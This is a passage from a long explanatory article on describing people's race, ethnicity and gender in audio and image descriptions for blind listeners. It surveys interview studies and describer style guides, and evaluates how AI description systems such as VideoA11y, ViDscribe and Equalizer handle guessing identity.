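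Fryer would go further and let performers describe themselves. Ebony Rose Dark, a blind, non-binary drag performer, uses the phrase "big red lips and swinging hips" in a self-description. The phrase would sound quite different coming from a white, non-disabled describer. In one set of short documentaries, the director asked all the interviewees to describe themselves on camera. One, an actor with a learning disability, said she was "really happy". Fryer thinks this may be more useful than her skin colour and hairstyle to someone who doesn't experience the world mainly through sight.

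The same person can be both a listener and a person described. Tracey, whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed, argued that blind people should get information comparable to what sighted people get from a photograph. Tracey, who is trans, also expected AI to misgender them regularly and called this "one more microaggression" from technology that is supposed to help. Both positions make sense, and a describer can come close to satisfying both by using a person's stated gender, or describing visible traits if the person hasn't stated one.

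People also ask for more information than they include in descriptions of themselves. Of the 22 interviewees who posted photographs at least monthly, 21 wrote descriptions for them, but only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities, and even those three didn't do so every time. Most said their friends already knew what they looked like. Sixteen of the other 19 said they might include these details if they were speaking publicly about race, gender or disability. This suggests that people decide whether to mention identity based more on the audience and topic than on any general rule.

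Mistakes about gender seemed to hurt more than mistakes about race. Nine of the 11 transgender and non-binary participants said that misrepresentation had significantly harmed them, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. The groups are too small for the exact gap to mean much, and people may never find out that others have misread their race. Sophie often learns that blind acquaintances assumed she was white because of how she talks. Aqua, who has put a lot of time and effort into teaching people to write image descriptions, found it painful to be misgendered in them.

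### Whether AI should describe appearance at all

Fifteen of the 25 interviewees raised AI bias before the interviewer did. When asked to weigh better access against the risk of misrepresentation, six of the 25 wanted AI descriptions of appearance released, in the hope that they would improve. Nine wanted companies to hold them back for now, and ten doubted that AI should describe appearance at all, given how companies use data and how much discrimination already exists.

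Parker supported release and preferred "something rather than nothing", even if some identities were wrong. Most images online had no description, so refusing AI would often mean getting nothing. Yvonne replied to this kind of argument that giving blind people information known to be biased treats them as if they deserved a lower standard. Sincere pointed out that a wrong description becomes a blind person's first impression of a picture, which they must unlearn if a sighted person corrects it.

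However, an AI system can also describe appearance without guessing identity. Twenty-four of the 25 said this would be more respectful, including at least five of the six who favoured release. An AI system could meet most of Parker's wish for access with "a person with cropped grey hair and brown skin".

AI descriptions have improved a lot since those interviews. In 2021 many participants used Seeing AI, an app that describes photographs, partly as a party game, because its guesses about age and gender were so erratic. It sometimes described Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. By 2025, 51% of the blind and low-vision users in the analysis by Hanuschock and Silverman were using AI descriptions at least daily, and 39% had used them for video. This strengthens the case for access, but it doesn't resolve Taylor's objection. Taylor,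 another of the 25 participants, observed that two people who look the same can have different genders, races and disabilities, so no AI could tell them apart by looking.

Wider use also makes errors more serious. In the 2025 survey, 21% of blind and low-vision users said that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Their examples include mistakes with tax forms and a tube of ointment whose instructions the AI read as "chew 4 tablets". People usually notice such mistakes because something seems inconsistent or another person checks. Listeners have no comparable way to notice a wrong "he", so surveying users about harm will probably miss most errors about identity, including those that harm the person described rather than the user.

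Bennett and colleagues advise against releasing AI descriptions of people's appearance for now. They would prefer software that helps human describers, for instance by prompting them to consider what they actually know about the person. Jiang and colleagues' interviewees were more permissive, depending on the video. They didn't want fully automated descriptions of professional productions, but considered them desirable for low- or no-budget clips, such as TikToks and videos from friends. A studio can ask its cast how they identify, and friends already know each other. With a stranger's TikTok, the system often has only the person's appearance to go on, so viewers are most willing to accept AI for some of the videos where it has the least evidence about identity.

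Twenty-four of the 25 participants in the 2021 study thought that people should control how AI describes them and be able to refuse analysis. One suggestion was for social media platforms to take pronouns from a person's profile. Participants who hadn't made their gender public wanted to choose which viewers would hear which description. Both ideas depend on the person having an account and knowing that the video exists, so they may not work for someone who walks through the background of another person's video.

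## Writing rules for describing people without guessing

Human describers often have to write about people they can't ask, and broadcasters, regulators and organisations of blind people have published rules for this. The clearest rule on identity is in Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5*, whose change log runs to April 2023. If a describer can't confirm someone's identity and the plot hasn't established it, the rule is "do not guess or assume racial, ethnic or gender identity". The describer should instead describe physical attributes, such as hair texture, skin colour, build and height. DescribePro's prompt contains a very similar rule for AI drafts.

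Netflix takes the same approach to food. A describer who can't confirm what a chef is chopping should write "herbs", because "parsley" might be wrong.

### How the advice changed

Older guides mostly advised describers to leave out race unless the story needed it. Dicapta quotes a rule from AMI, a Canadian media organisation, that identifying characters by race was "not required unless there is relevancy to plot, motivation or background". The University of Hawaii's *AD Conventions (Principles)* cites a 2010 comparison of guidelines from six countries, which found that the guidelines agreed on most points but did not all address race or ethnicity. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, told describers in its *Code on Television Access Services* (2015) to cover characters as far as the storyline required, and added only that ethnicity "may be significant".

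According to Dicapta, describers left race out because they didn't want to draw attention to differences between people, and because they regarded racial categories as subjective and varying from place to place.

A test of relevance depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. A theatre professional told Hutchinson and colleagues that the test raises a question of power, and VocalEyes acknowledged that its describers were mostly white and non-disabled, and often much older than the actors. Describers who think race is relevant only when a character isn't white make white the unstated default.

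The American Council of the Blind's *Audio Description Standards* (2009) already included a rule to prevent this. Describers were to identify race only if it was "known and vital to the comprehension of content". If they did, they had to give the skin colour of every main character. Under the standards, it is "unacceptable" to mention race only for people who aren't white.

Later guides stopped requiring a link to the plot. Hutchinson and colleagues published their principles in September 2020 and connected the need for change with that year's Black Lives Matter protests. One principle is that almost any detail will be relevant to someone in the audience. In July 2021, Hutchinson spoke on a panel about the subject at the American Council of the Blind's convention. The Council released the panel as *Describing race, skin color, ethnicity, gender and disability in todays audio description*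 (ACB Media, 2021).

The British regulator Ofcom followed in 2024 with *Ensuring the quality of TV and on-demand services*, a statement that revised its best-practice guidelines. Ofcom now asks describers to pay attention to ethnicity and disability even when the plot doesn't depend on them. Its *Plain English Summary Best Practice Guidelines* explains that people with sight loss "might want to know when people like them are represented on screen".

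Mentioning ethnicity more often gives describers more occasions to guess it. Ofcom recommends describing ethnicity but doesn't explain how describers should find it out. Netflix and DCMP address this by asking for fuller descriptions of everyone and forbidding assumptions.

| Guide | When to mention race or ethnicity | If the describer doesn't know it | Treating people alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Council of the Blind, 2009 | When known and vital to understanding | Leave it out | If race matters, give all main characters' skin colour |
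| Ofcom, 2015 | When relevant to the story | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Hutchinson and colleagues, 2020 | Wherever possible, with the actor's input | Consult the actor or company | Name white people as white |
| Netflix, version 2.5 | When confirmed or established in the plot | Describe physical attributes | Describe all main and relevant supporting characters consistently |
| DCMP, current version | When time allows, especially if it affects the meaning | Use general terms | Include white people |
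| Ofcom, 2024 | Even when the plot doesn't need it | No specific rule | Don't give skin colour only for minority characters |

Guides continue to change. Prime Video updated its guide in September 2025 and announced another version with minor changes in *Supply Chain Updates, January 2026*.

Some describers doubt that race deserves this much attention. Joel Snyder, the director of the American Council of the Blind's Audio Description Project, writes in a reply to Hutchinson and colleagues that "We can't 'see' race". A white South African once asked him whether he would become "African-American" by taking American citizenship. Snyder also argues that blind people will always say yes when asked whether they want to know a character's race, which doesn't show that race should come before other visual details. This is a fair criticism of narrow survey questions, but the people Bennett and colleagues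 interviewed gave specific reasons for wanting to know, such as finding out who the media represent.

A small difference in a rule's wording can affect whether describers feel free to guess. The 2009 standards, which Snyder helped compile, allow race if it is known *and* vital, so a describer who doesn't know a character's race leaves it out. Notes on Snyder's training at the University of Illinois say that describers should convey race or skin colour "when known or if it is important to the content", which a describer could read as permission to guess when race is important to a scene. The notes are probably loosely worded, since they allow a family relationship only when it is known or established. But a developer who copied the sentence about race into a prompt might encourage a model to guess in the scenes where a mistake would do the most damage.

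These rules rest mainly on experience. The American Council of the Blind states that the documents behind its standards generally did not come from scientific research. DCMP's experts cut 204 recommendations to 63 and then invited public comment. That process is good for finding out what professionals agree on, but it doesn't test whether listeners form fewer false beliefs.

### A drafting procedure

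The guides mostly list principles without ranking them, and two principles can conflict. A describer told both to represent diversity and not to guess needs to know which takes priority. The following order resolves most conflicts and applies to each identity claim in a draft, including pronouns.

1. **Find the source.** For a real person, the best source is the person's own statement. For a fictional character, it is the script or the production's notes. Dialogue, on-screen text and reliable public records can also establish identity, although a character may lie and a caption may be wrong. If the only support is someone's face, clothes, accent, surname or surroundings, go to step 5.
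2. **Find the moment.** Note when the source appears, and whether the film deliberately keeps the fact from its audience until then.
3. **Decide whether it matters here.** Describers in the VocalEyes workshops proposed asking whether leaving a fact out would put listeners at a disadvantage in understanding or engaging with the production. Check too whether listeners can already hear the fact in the dialogue.
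4. **Compare the treatment of other people.** If one person's race goes in, the race of others of similar importance should go in too, including white people. If the describer can establish it only for some of them, visible traits for everyone may be fairer.
5. **Replace what nothing supports.** Use a name, a role or visible traits, depending on the time available and what listeners need to tell people apart.

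Describers should consider the source of a detail before its relevance, because a guess doesn't become more reliable when more depends on it. If a character's race is central to a scene and the describer doesn't know it, the describer should check the script or ask the producer.

Step 3 removes identity claims that listeners have already heard. When a woman on screen says "As a Black woman, I was nervous about moving here", the narrator doesn't need to call her a Black woman. Ofcom tells describers to avoid repeating what the dialogue makes clear. The narrator mainly has to supply facts from sources listeners can't hear, such as a caption or the script.

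Roles and relationships need the same check as race and gender. A white coat doesn't make someone a doctor, and an older woman collecting a child from school may not be the mother. The American Council of the Blind applies the same reasoning to age. A describer can't see that a person is 60, so they should cite the features that suggest it. The standards allow shortcuts such as "in his sixties" when time is short, but make no such exception for race.

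### The chilli clip, second by second

The original draft for the opening shot was "A Hispanic man chops chillies". Suppose the clip has pauses at the times below and the cook keeps preparing the dish.

| Second | What the clip has established | Narration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the cook's identity | "A cook with cropped grey hair and brown skin chops chillies." |
| 12 | Still nothing | "The cook scrapes the seeds into a bowl." |
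| 25 | A name and title, from the caption | "A caption names the cook: Dr Ana Ruiz." |
| 29 | Nothing new | "Ruiz tips the chillies into a pan." |
| 32 | "She", and where she learned the dish, from the colleague | None, because the colleague is speaking |
| 38 | Nothing new | "Ruiz lifts a spoon to her lips." |

"Cook" describes what the person is doing, whereas "chef" implies a profession, which chopping chillies doesn't establish. If the first pause lasts only two seconds, "A cook chops chillies" fits, and the hair and skin tone can be described at second 12. Netflix recommends this kind of gradual description when time is short.

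At second 25, the narration repeats "the cook" so that listeners know Dr Ruiz is the person at the chopping board. The caption doesn't give a gender, and although Ana is usually a woman's name, the narrator can easily say "Ruiz" instead of "she" for the next seven seconds.

The description can then use "her" at second 38 because the colleague called Ruiz "she". If Ruiz later gave a different pronoun, that would outweigh the colleague's word.

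A describer who has watched the whole clip could also begin with "Dr Ana Ruiz chops chillies", which is five words, the same length as the original draft. The describer could then use "she" straight away, because the colleague's remark is already available as a source. Netflix prefers to leave characters unnamed until the film introduces them, but allows earlier naming for timing or clarity. Naming her early spoils nothing in a recipe video, so it is probably the best choice if pauses are short. The gradual version is closer to the experience of sighted viewers, who also learn the name at second 25.

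None of these lines mentions ethnicity, because neither the surname nor the reference to Oaxaca establishes it. A Filipino doctor named Ruiz who had taken a cookery course in Oaxaca could appear in the same clip. Even a cook born in Oaxaca might identify as Zapotec or Mixtec, two of the region's Indigenous peoples, rather than Hispanic.

If Ruiz said "I'm Mexican American, and this was my grandmother's recipe", that would establish her ethnicity, and listeners would hear it from her. If the same fact appeared only in a caption, the narrator should read it out, because listeners would otherwise miss it.

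### Does describing skin tone only pass the guess to the listener?

Many listeners who hear "brown skin", "Ruiz" and "Oaxaca" will still conclude that the cook is Hispanic, so readers may reasonably ask what the rewrite has achieved.

Listeners may still guess Ruiz's ethnicity after the rewrite, but the narrator no longer states one. If Ruiz turns out to be Filipino, the description "brown skin" is still accurate, and listeners who guessed wrong can recognise that the mistake was their own. A narrator who said "Hispanic" would have given every listener the same false information.

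The objection is much stronger when a describer uses traits to hint at race or ethnicity. In the audio introductions that Hutchinson and colleagues read, describers sometimes used nationality, religious dress or props to suggest that a character wasn't white. A describer who has guessed that Ruiz is Hispanic could do something similar by choosing details that suggest it. Comparing the descriptions of Ruiz and her colleague would reveal this. If Ruiz gets "brown skin and dark eyes" and the colleague gets "a blue apron", the describer is still communicating a guess. Giving both people's hair and skin tone, or both people's clothes, would fix it.

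Hutchinson and colleagues also argue against relying on traits alone. They write that describers "see Blackness, and Whiteness, not simply shades and textures of hair and skin". In their view, a describer who reports only shades hides a perception that every sighted person in the theatre shares. Snyder claims the opposite, that nobody can see race.

Sighted people see others as Black or white, but what they see may not match how the person identifies. A theatre describer can usually check by asking the actor or the company, although someone describing a stranger's video often can't.

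Saying that the cook "appears Hispanic" is more honest than saying she "is Hispanic", but it still gives listeners the describer's guess without the evidence, and it leaves out to whom she appears that way.

### Pronouns and "person"

"Person" is accurate for anyone, but a narrator who uses it only when someone's gender seems unclear draws attention to the people the word was supposed to protect. After "a man in a suit" and "a woman with a pram", the phrase "a person in a raincoat" suggests that the narrator couldn't decide on the third figure's gender. A narrator should use "person" or a role for everyone whose gender isn't established.

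Roles usually sound more natural. The University of South Carolina's *writing audio descriptions* recommends "police officer" over "policeman", and Fryer suggests "performer", "artist" or "dancer" for someone who wouldn't choose a gendered noun. In other videos, "the driver", "the speaker" or "the goalkeeper" would work the same way.

The professional guides use gendered nouns in their examples. Netflix's example of how to introduce a name is "a bearded man, Jack", and Ofcom's 2015 code suggests "the tall man". This is normally fine in a scripted drama, because the script establishes that Jack is a man. A model that copied the pattern when describing home videos would be inferring gender from a beard.

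Many pronouns are easy to remove. "The cook wipes his knife" can become "The cook wipes the knife". Ofcom's 2015 code advised describers to use names more often than in normal speech, because "he" and "she" become confusing when several people are talking. Avoiding pronouns for people of unknown gender therefore doesn't require an unusual style.

When someone's pronoun is established as "they", the narrator should use it. One listener told Hutchinson and colleagues about a description that used "they" because the people being described had asked for it. The listener noticed that the rest of the audience didn't get this information, and called the experience "not good, not bad, just different". Some describers thought a brief explanation of the pronoun would help.

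A describer who checks only nouns and pronouns would miss assumptions about gender that can enter through adjectives and connecting words. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that "puny" and "petite" both mean small, but people usually apply the first to men and the second to women. They also quote an introduction that describes a character as tomboyish "despite her burgeoning beauty", which implies that beautiful girls aren't normally tomboys.

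### Choosing words for skin tone

DCMP recommends basic colours and shades. A describer could choose a few terms for skin, such as "pale", "light brown", "brown" and "dark brown", and use them for the whole cast. "Tanned" implies that the sun caused the colour. The 2009 standards suggest "olive-skinned", but olives are green or black, so the phrase may mean little to someone unfamiliar with it.

Broader terms don't solve the problem. A describer writing in Talk Description to Me's *Describing Race and Skin Tone* (2020) considers "Person of Colour" respectful but too vague to be useful to a blind listener. It is also a claim about identity, so a describer who doesn't know the person's background would still be guessing.

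Because lighting changes how skin looks, describers should check several shots before choosing a term, then keep to it. Netflix asks for a glossary of common descriptors to keep wording consistent across episodes, which could include skin tones. Such a glossary would also help an AI system that processes a film in short sections.

The order of traits may matter too. Fryer cites a psychological hypothesis that adjectives heard early have more influence than those heard later. If "brown skin" comes first in Ruiz's description and "pale skin" comes last in her colleague's, listeners may pay more attention to Ruiz's skin color. Describing everyone in a fixed order, such as hair, then skin, then clothing, avoids this without adding words.

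### Crowds, public figures and archive film

It's impossible to describe every person in a crowd, but "diverse" doesn't tell listeners much. Hutchinson and colleagues warn against using "diverse" or "multi-ethnic" alone. As a better summary, they give "predominantly young British South Asian actors" for a cast, which a theatre company can confirm. For a stranger's video, the describer could write "About forty people, with skin from pale to dark brown, fill the square".

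The narrator can use words such as "marchers", "fans" and "passengers" to describe a crowd without guessing anyone's gender. The narrator should read out a banner that says "Women's March", since it names the event, but the banner doesn't establish that everyone behind it is a woman.

A public figure's name often tells viewers more than any list of traits. Ofcom's 2015 code illustrates this with Tower Bridge, for which "a turreted bridge" isn't enough when sighted viewers recognise it. Similarly, "a person in a dark suit" would be a poor description of a president whom nearly every viewer recognises. Netflix advises describers to consider how well known a real person is in each territory. Where the person is less well known, viewers may need a name and a short description.

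DCMP, which writes for schoolchildren, makes a different choice in its *Sesame Street* example. It names the regular characters but describes guests by their physical attributes, even if they are celebrities. Children may not know the celebrity, so the name wouldn't help them much.

A describer still has to confirm who the person is from evidence such as a caption, the credits or dialogue, because a resemblance isn't enough. A reliable record of how the person describes themselves can then establish their pronouns or ethnicity. The describer should use the most recent record, since a transgender person in a twenty-year-old interview may now have a different name and pronoun. Step 3 still determines whether the description should mention ethnicity, which it probably shouldn't in a weather forecast.

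News is harder to describe because describers often have little time and can't watch ahead. For live events such as inaugurations and disaster coverage, the American Council of the Blind suggests using some silences to describe the overall scene. Crime footage needs particular care because a wrong racial label could cast suspicion on a whole group. For a blurry security video, "A hooded figure climbs over the counter" is enough.

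Black-and-white archive film shows only shades of grey, so a describer can't report "brown skin" as something visible. DCMP asks describers to be specific about archive material. A describer can write "In black-and-white footage, a person in a flat cap loads crates" so that listeners know why colours are missing.

Old captions may also contain racial terms that people no longer accept. Netflix tells describers to avoid outdated words and not to censor what is on screen. The narrator can follow both rules by saying "A caption reads" before reading the caption as written, and using current language elsewhere. The caption shows how the film-makers classified the people in the footage, which may not be how those people saw themselves.

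### Late reveals and plots about race

Some films conceal a character's identity. Suppose a knight in full armour wins a tournament, takes off the helmet and turns out to be the king's daughter. "He" would be false and "she" would spoil the surprise, so the narrator should say "the knight" until the reveal. If the herald calls the knight "sir", listeners will hear that mistake in the dialogue. The narrator should refer to the other knights the same way, because a single character without a pronoun would give the secret away.

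Ofcom and Netflix both make this exception for names, and it extends easily to gender, ethnicity and family relationships. Netflix tells describers to include relationships once the story has revealed them. An AI system that processes the whole script first needs this rule more than one that works scene by scene, because it already has access to the ending when it describes the opening.

In other films, everyone knows a character's race from the start and the plot depends on it. Snyder's example is *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner*, in which a white woman brings her Black fiancé home to meet her parents. He argues that a describer would fail both the audience and the film by not describing Sidney Poitier as Black and Katharine Hepburn, Spencer Tracy and Katharine Houghton as white. The procedure leads to the same answer, because the script establishes the characters' race and the story makes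 no sense without it. The description should therefore state everyone's race, and "a man with dark skin" would be too vague.

The describer also has to distinguish actors from characters. An actor may play someone of a different ethnicity or gender, so the script's account of the character doesn't establish the actor's. One describer told Hutchinson and colleagues that they start with the performer's stated heritage and then add a description of the character. Ofcom suggests that broadcasters offer online audio introductions for details about diversity that don't fit in the soundtrack. These introductions would be a good place for actors' descriptions of themselves.

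Stories about racial passing are the hardest to describe, because other characters are wrong about someone's race and the audience may not know it yet. Some describers already attribute insulting words to the characters who use them, as in "the other characters refer to her as 'fat'". The same technique works for race. If a clerk in a film takes a woman for white, the narrator can say "The clerk glances at her and ticks the box marked 'White'". This tells listeners what the clerk believes without confirming it or revealing the truth.

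## Experiments in making AI models hold back from guessing

Netflix tells human describers not to guess anyone's race, ethnicity or gender, and developers can give an AI model the same rule. Several research teams have put this rule in their prompts, and in the one large set of user studies, blind and sighted people rated the resulting descriptions highly. But none of these teams reported how often the model still guessed. Other researchers have given the model transcripts and titles so that it has less to guess, or have changed how the model handles gender.

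### Forty-two rules in one prompt

Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues (2025), in *VideoA11y*, compiled the rules that several later systems reuse. They started with 154 guidelines from Netflix, Ofcom, DCMP and Media Access Canada, written for human describers. They removed duplicates, then dropped rules that a multimodal model could not follow. These were rules about voice and sound, and rules that depend on context, such as one about including relationships between characters once the story has revealed them. After shortening and merging, 42 rules remained.

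Rule 33, the rule against guessing, applies "if unable to confirm or if not established in the plot", and the rest of it repeats Netflix's wording exactly. Rule 32 gives the alternative, which is to describe traits such as hair, skin, eyes and build consistently for everyone.

Other rules in the same prompt encourage the opposite. Under rule 36, the model should mention race when it is important to the content, and under rule 23, it should describe what it sees without filtering anything out. Rule 34 repeats Netflix's "a bearded man, Jack" pattern for introducing characters. The prompt doesn't rank the rules, so it's unclear what the model should do when a person's race seems important but nothing has established it.

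To choose frames, the system measures how much each frame differs from the one before, smooths out small fluctuations, and keeps the frames where the change peaks. It sends these keyframes and the 42 rules to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. If the video has a human-written caption, the system sends that too and asks the model to revise it. Li and colleagues ran this process on 40,000 captioned videos from three existing collections to create VideoA11y-40K, a dataset for training other models.

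### What the raters were judging

Li and colleagues ran five studies in which people rated how descriptive, objective, accurate and clear descriptions were. The objectivity rating is the most relevant to guessing.

| Who rated | What they compared | Result for "objective" |
|---|---|---|
| 150 sighted crowd workers | GPT-4V and an open model, Video-LLaVA, both with the 42 rules | GPT-4V scored higher |
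| 150 other sighted crowd workers | Captions by untrained people, GPT-4V without the rules, GPT-4V with them | GPT-4V with the rules scored highest |
| 47 sighted crowd workers | GPT-4V with the rules, and four researchers who followed the same rules | No reliable difference |
| 7 professional describers | The same descriptions as the 47 crowd workers | No reliable difference |
| 40 blind and low-vision people | Captions by untrained people, GPT-4V with the rules | 5.79 for the captions, 8.33 for GPT-4V, out of 10 |

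The blind and low-vision participants each watched five videos twice, once with the human captions as audio description and once with the AI descriptions. The order varied, and nobody told them which was which. They preferred the AI version in 180 of 200 comparisons.

This is good evidence that the AI descriptions were more useful than the captions they replaced. It is weaker evidence about the rules, because the captions came from hurried annotators who weren't writing for blind people. Across the whole dataset, the AI descriptions average 52 words and the original captions 20.

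The study that compared GPT-4V with and without the rules is a fairer test. The rules raised its ratings on all four qualities, including objectivity. But the model received all 42 rules at once, and nobody tested the prompt with only rule 33 removed, so the rise in objectivity could have come entirely from other rules, such as the one against giving opinions.

The definition of "objective" that participants read also makes the rating hard to interpret. It rules out guessing racial or gender identity "unless explicitly clear", and gives "a woman and a man" as a good way to refer to two people whose relationship is unknown. A rater who followed this definition could give full marks to a description that infers everyone's gender from their looks.

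Suppose an untrained annotator captioned the chilli clip "A happy guy makes dinner for his family", and the AI system wrote "A man with cropped grey hair chops chillies on a board". The second caption deserves a much higher score for objectivity because it doesn't invent a mood or a family. But both captions state, without support, that the cook is a man.

The blind and low-vision participants' ratings for the four qualities also rose by similar amounts, between 2.5 and 3.1 points, so the ratings may partly reflect an overall preference for the AI version.

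The professional describers also preferred the AI descriptions, choosing them for 33 of the 47 videos. One describer wanted even more detail, including "gender identity, race, approximate age". If raters favor descriptions with more detail about people, tuning a system to their preferences may lead it to guess more.

### A rule about the plot for a model without the dialogue

Li and colleagues removed rules that depend on context, but rule 33 also depends on it. To apply the rule, a model has to know what the plot has established, and GPT-4V received only still frames and sometimes a short caption. In the chilli clip, GPT-4V would not receive the colleague's "she".

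Taken literally, the rule would require the model to avoid gendered words for Ruiz throughout. That would prevent the wrong "man" in the first shot, but it would also leave out a fact that the dialogue later establishes. The prompt doesn't say what counts as confirmation, so the model could instead treat a short haircut as confirmation that Ruiz is a man.

The human captions may introduce their own guesses, like those in Flickr30K and COCO. If the existing caption reads "a man is cooking", GPT-4V has to identify "man" as unsupported and replace it while revising. Nothing in the frames would contradict the word, and the model might even treat the caption as the confirmation that rule 33 requires.

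Without the captions, however, GPT-4V made mistakes, such as describing tai chi as a dance routine and inventing a scene in which someone pushed envelopes through a mail slot. A developer could keep most of the benefit of leaving the captions out by instead replacing their gendered and racial words before the model reads them, though Li and colleagues didn't try this.

Any guesses left in a dataset's descriptions can spread to models trained on them. Li and colleagues trained two open models on VideoA11y-40K and had GPT-4o score their descriptions, using the dataset's own descriptions as the correct answers. The larger model scored 3.39 out of 5 for objectivity with the 42 rules in its prompt and 3.94 after the extra training. Part of that gain may reflect closer imitation of the dataset. If the dataset's description uses "a man" and the model's uses "a person", GPT-4o could mark the more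 careful description down as less precise.

### The same rule in later systems

*Describe Now* (Cheema, Seifi and Fazli, 2025) used the 42 rules in a video player that gives descriptions on request. Twenty blind and low-vision people watched seven short videos and pressed one key for a concise description of about 25 words or another for a detailed one of about 100. GPT-4V had written both versions in advance from batches of ten frames, one for each second of video. The researchers prompted it to reread the rules after drafting and correct anything that didn't follow them.

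Cheema and colleagues state that they didn't evaluate whether the descriptions fully followed the rules. Their published samples suggest that the model didn't apply rule 33 strictly. The concise description of one moment in an exercise video refers to "the instructor", while the detailed description calls the same person "the woman" and then "she". Samples from two other videos begin with "A man" and "A woman". The soundtracks may have established these people's genders, but the model received no audio.

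None of the samples mentions anyone's race, as the rule requires. None mentions skin tone either, although rule 32 lists skin among the traits to describe. These few sentences can't show how often the model guessed, but the exercise example shows that the prompt didn't prevent gendered words and that a longer description of the same second of video can add one.

The participants' comments suggest that describing people too cautiously is also a risk. One complained that human narrators are so careful when describing people that listeners "lose some of the experience". Another said that a narrator who is embarrassed to describe something should give the job to someone else. These listeners might find "a person chops chillies" evasive and would probably prefer "a person with cropped grey hair and brown skin". That description may not suit everyone, as a participant who has been blind from birth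 said that the colours in the descriptions made no sense to her.

Cheema and colleagues came closest to checking compliance in their study of DescribePro, the editing tool whose prompt also contains the 42 rules. They asked a GPT model to list the rules that each description had not used. Every rule was used in at least 65% of the descriptions, and the rules a description left out were irrelevant to its video, such as guidance on race in an instructional video.

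This method works poorly for a prohibition such as rule 33, because a description obeys it by leaving something out. A mention of hair colour is enough to show that the rule about hair was used, but finding a violation of rule 33 requires comparing each "man" or "she" with the evidence in the video. A GPT model also judged descriptions that a GPT model had drafted, so both might apply the same standard for what counts as a guess. One professional who tried the tool doubted that AI could yet handle some of the nuances of describing race.

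*ViDscribe* (Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and kept rule 33 word for word. The system describes any YouTube video and lets viewers adjust the length, frequency and style of the narration. The model receives the video along with the rules, so it could use what people say, but the study didn't test whether it does so when choosing how to describe people.

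Eight blind people used ViDscribe for a week on 81 videos they chose. They customised 51 of these and wrote their own instructions for 12. Five instructions asked for characters' names, and two asked for people's apparent age and physical health. Cheema and colleagues report no requests about race or gender, but a week with eight people is too little to conclude that blind viewers don't want this information.

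The video may establish a person's name. Apparent health is a guess from looks, much like apparent ethnicity, though the word "apparent" at least makes that clear. A viewer's request for everyone's ethnicity would conflict with rule 33. ViDscribe's prompt requires the model to prioritise the viewer's instructions while adhering to the general rules, without specifying how to do both. Giving viewers the final say on length or colour is sensible because those choices affect only them. Guesses about identity also affect the person on screen, so it would be safer not to let viewers override rule 33.

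ViDscribe's second feature, which lets viewers pause a video and ask about it, has less protection against guessing. The eight participants asked 66 questions, often about the scene or how people looked. The separate prompt for these answers doesn't contain the 42 rules, and it has no instruction against guessing when a viewer asks, for example, "Is the cook a man or a woman?" The prompt also includes the narration already written for the video, so if the narration wrongly calls someone a man, the answer could repeat the error.

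The system sometimes failed on questions that required it to connect a voice with a face. For example, one viewer asked who had said "I'm not on your team". A system that can't tell who is speaking, or about whom, will also have trouble recognizing that the colleague's "she" refers to the cook.

### Giving the model names and dialogue

Do and colleagues' prompts for ADx3 supply the transcript, title, summary and earlier descriptions, which could make guessing identity unnecessary, though the prompts don't include a rule against it.

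Without this context, even the concise draft for the *Star Wars* trailer used "a woman". After Do and colleagues added it, the model wrote the character's name, "Rey". The name is more useful to a listener than any description of her looks, and it avoids a gendered noun.

The prompt instructs the model to always use specific character names from the context, and "not 'person' or 'woman'". This suits a film trailer, where viewers can expect to know who the characters are. In a home video, it could lead the model to attach a name from the title to the wrong person. It also discourages the model from using "person" for someone the video never identifies.

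Seven accessibility specialists rated three models' descriptions of ten videos, for a total of 210 evaluations. One of the seven criteria was "Equal", meaning objective and unbiased language. Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o both averaged 4.41 out of 5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 4.56. Each model scored higher on this criterion than on any other. The averages for factual accuracy were between 3.63 and 3.94.

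"Equal" has the same weakness as VideoA11y's "objective". Its scale covers personal interpretation, bias and commentary, but doesn't mention race or gender. "A Hispanic man chops chillies" contains no commentary, so a specialist could reasonably give it a 5. Another criterion encourages inference by favouring "a boy in a soccer uniform" over "a boy in red jersey and tall socks", because the first phrase tells the listener more. Inferring a uniform from a jersey is usually harmless, but a model could just as easily treat "Hispanic" as a more informative version of "brown skin".

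The models also had few chances to guess wrongly about strangers in these videos. Four came from well-known films, including a *Frozen* teaser about a snowman and a reindeer. Others showed bald eagles, Jane Goodall with chimpanzees, a children's science lesson, and tutorials on pickles, origami and make-up. The specialists could notice a wrong pronoun for the film character Rey, but nobody had asked the people in the tutorials how they identify. No blind viewers took part in the ratings.

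### Training a model to be unsure

Unlike a prompt, training changes the model itself, and it can alter the probabilities that the model gives to words such as "man", "woman" and "person". An early attempt was Equalizer, a captioning system that Hendricks and colleagues published in 2018. They wanted to stop the system from inferring gender from surroundings, such as by calling someone a man because there is a snowboard in the picture.

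Equalizer learns from ordinary captioned photographs and from copies in which each person is masked. Hendricks and colleagues made the copies by taking the outlines of people that COCO supplies and filling them with the picture's average colour. This removes the evidence about the person but leaves the surroundings visible, such as a snowboard and snow.

The training then combines three penalties. One is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the word that the human caption used. A second applies to the covered pictures, at each point where the human caption has "man" or "woman":

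confusion penalty = |P(woman) − P(man)|

Suppose a model describing a covered snowboarder gives "man" a probability of 0.6, "woman" 0.1 and "person" 0.3. The penalty is 0.5. If it gives "man" and "woman" 0.3 each and "person" 0.4, the penalty is zero and "person" becomes the most likely word. The formula doesn't directly reward "person", though. Probabilities of 0.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman" also result in no penalty, and the system would still have to choose one of them.

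The third penalty applies to the uncovered pictures. If the human caption says "woman", it is:

confidence penalty = P(man) ÷ P(woman)

The actual formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person", the penalty is 0.4. It is still 0.4 when the probabilities are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65. Hendricks and colleagues chose this ratio so that the model could favour "person" without increasing the penalty. In the total, they gave the confusion penalty ten times the weight of each of the others.

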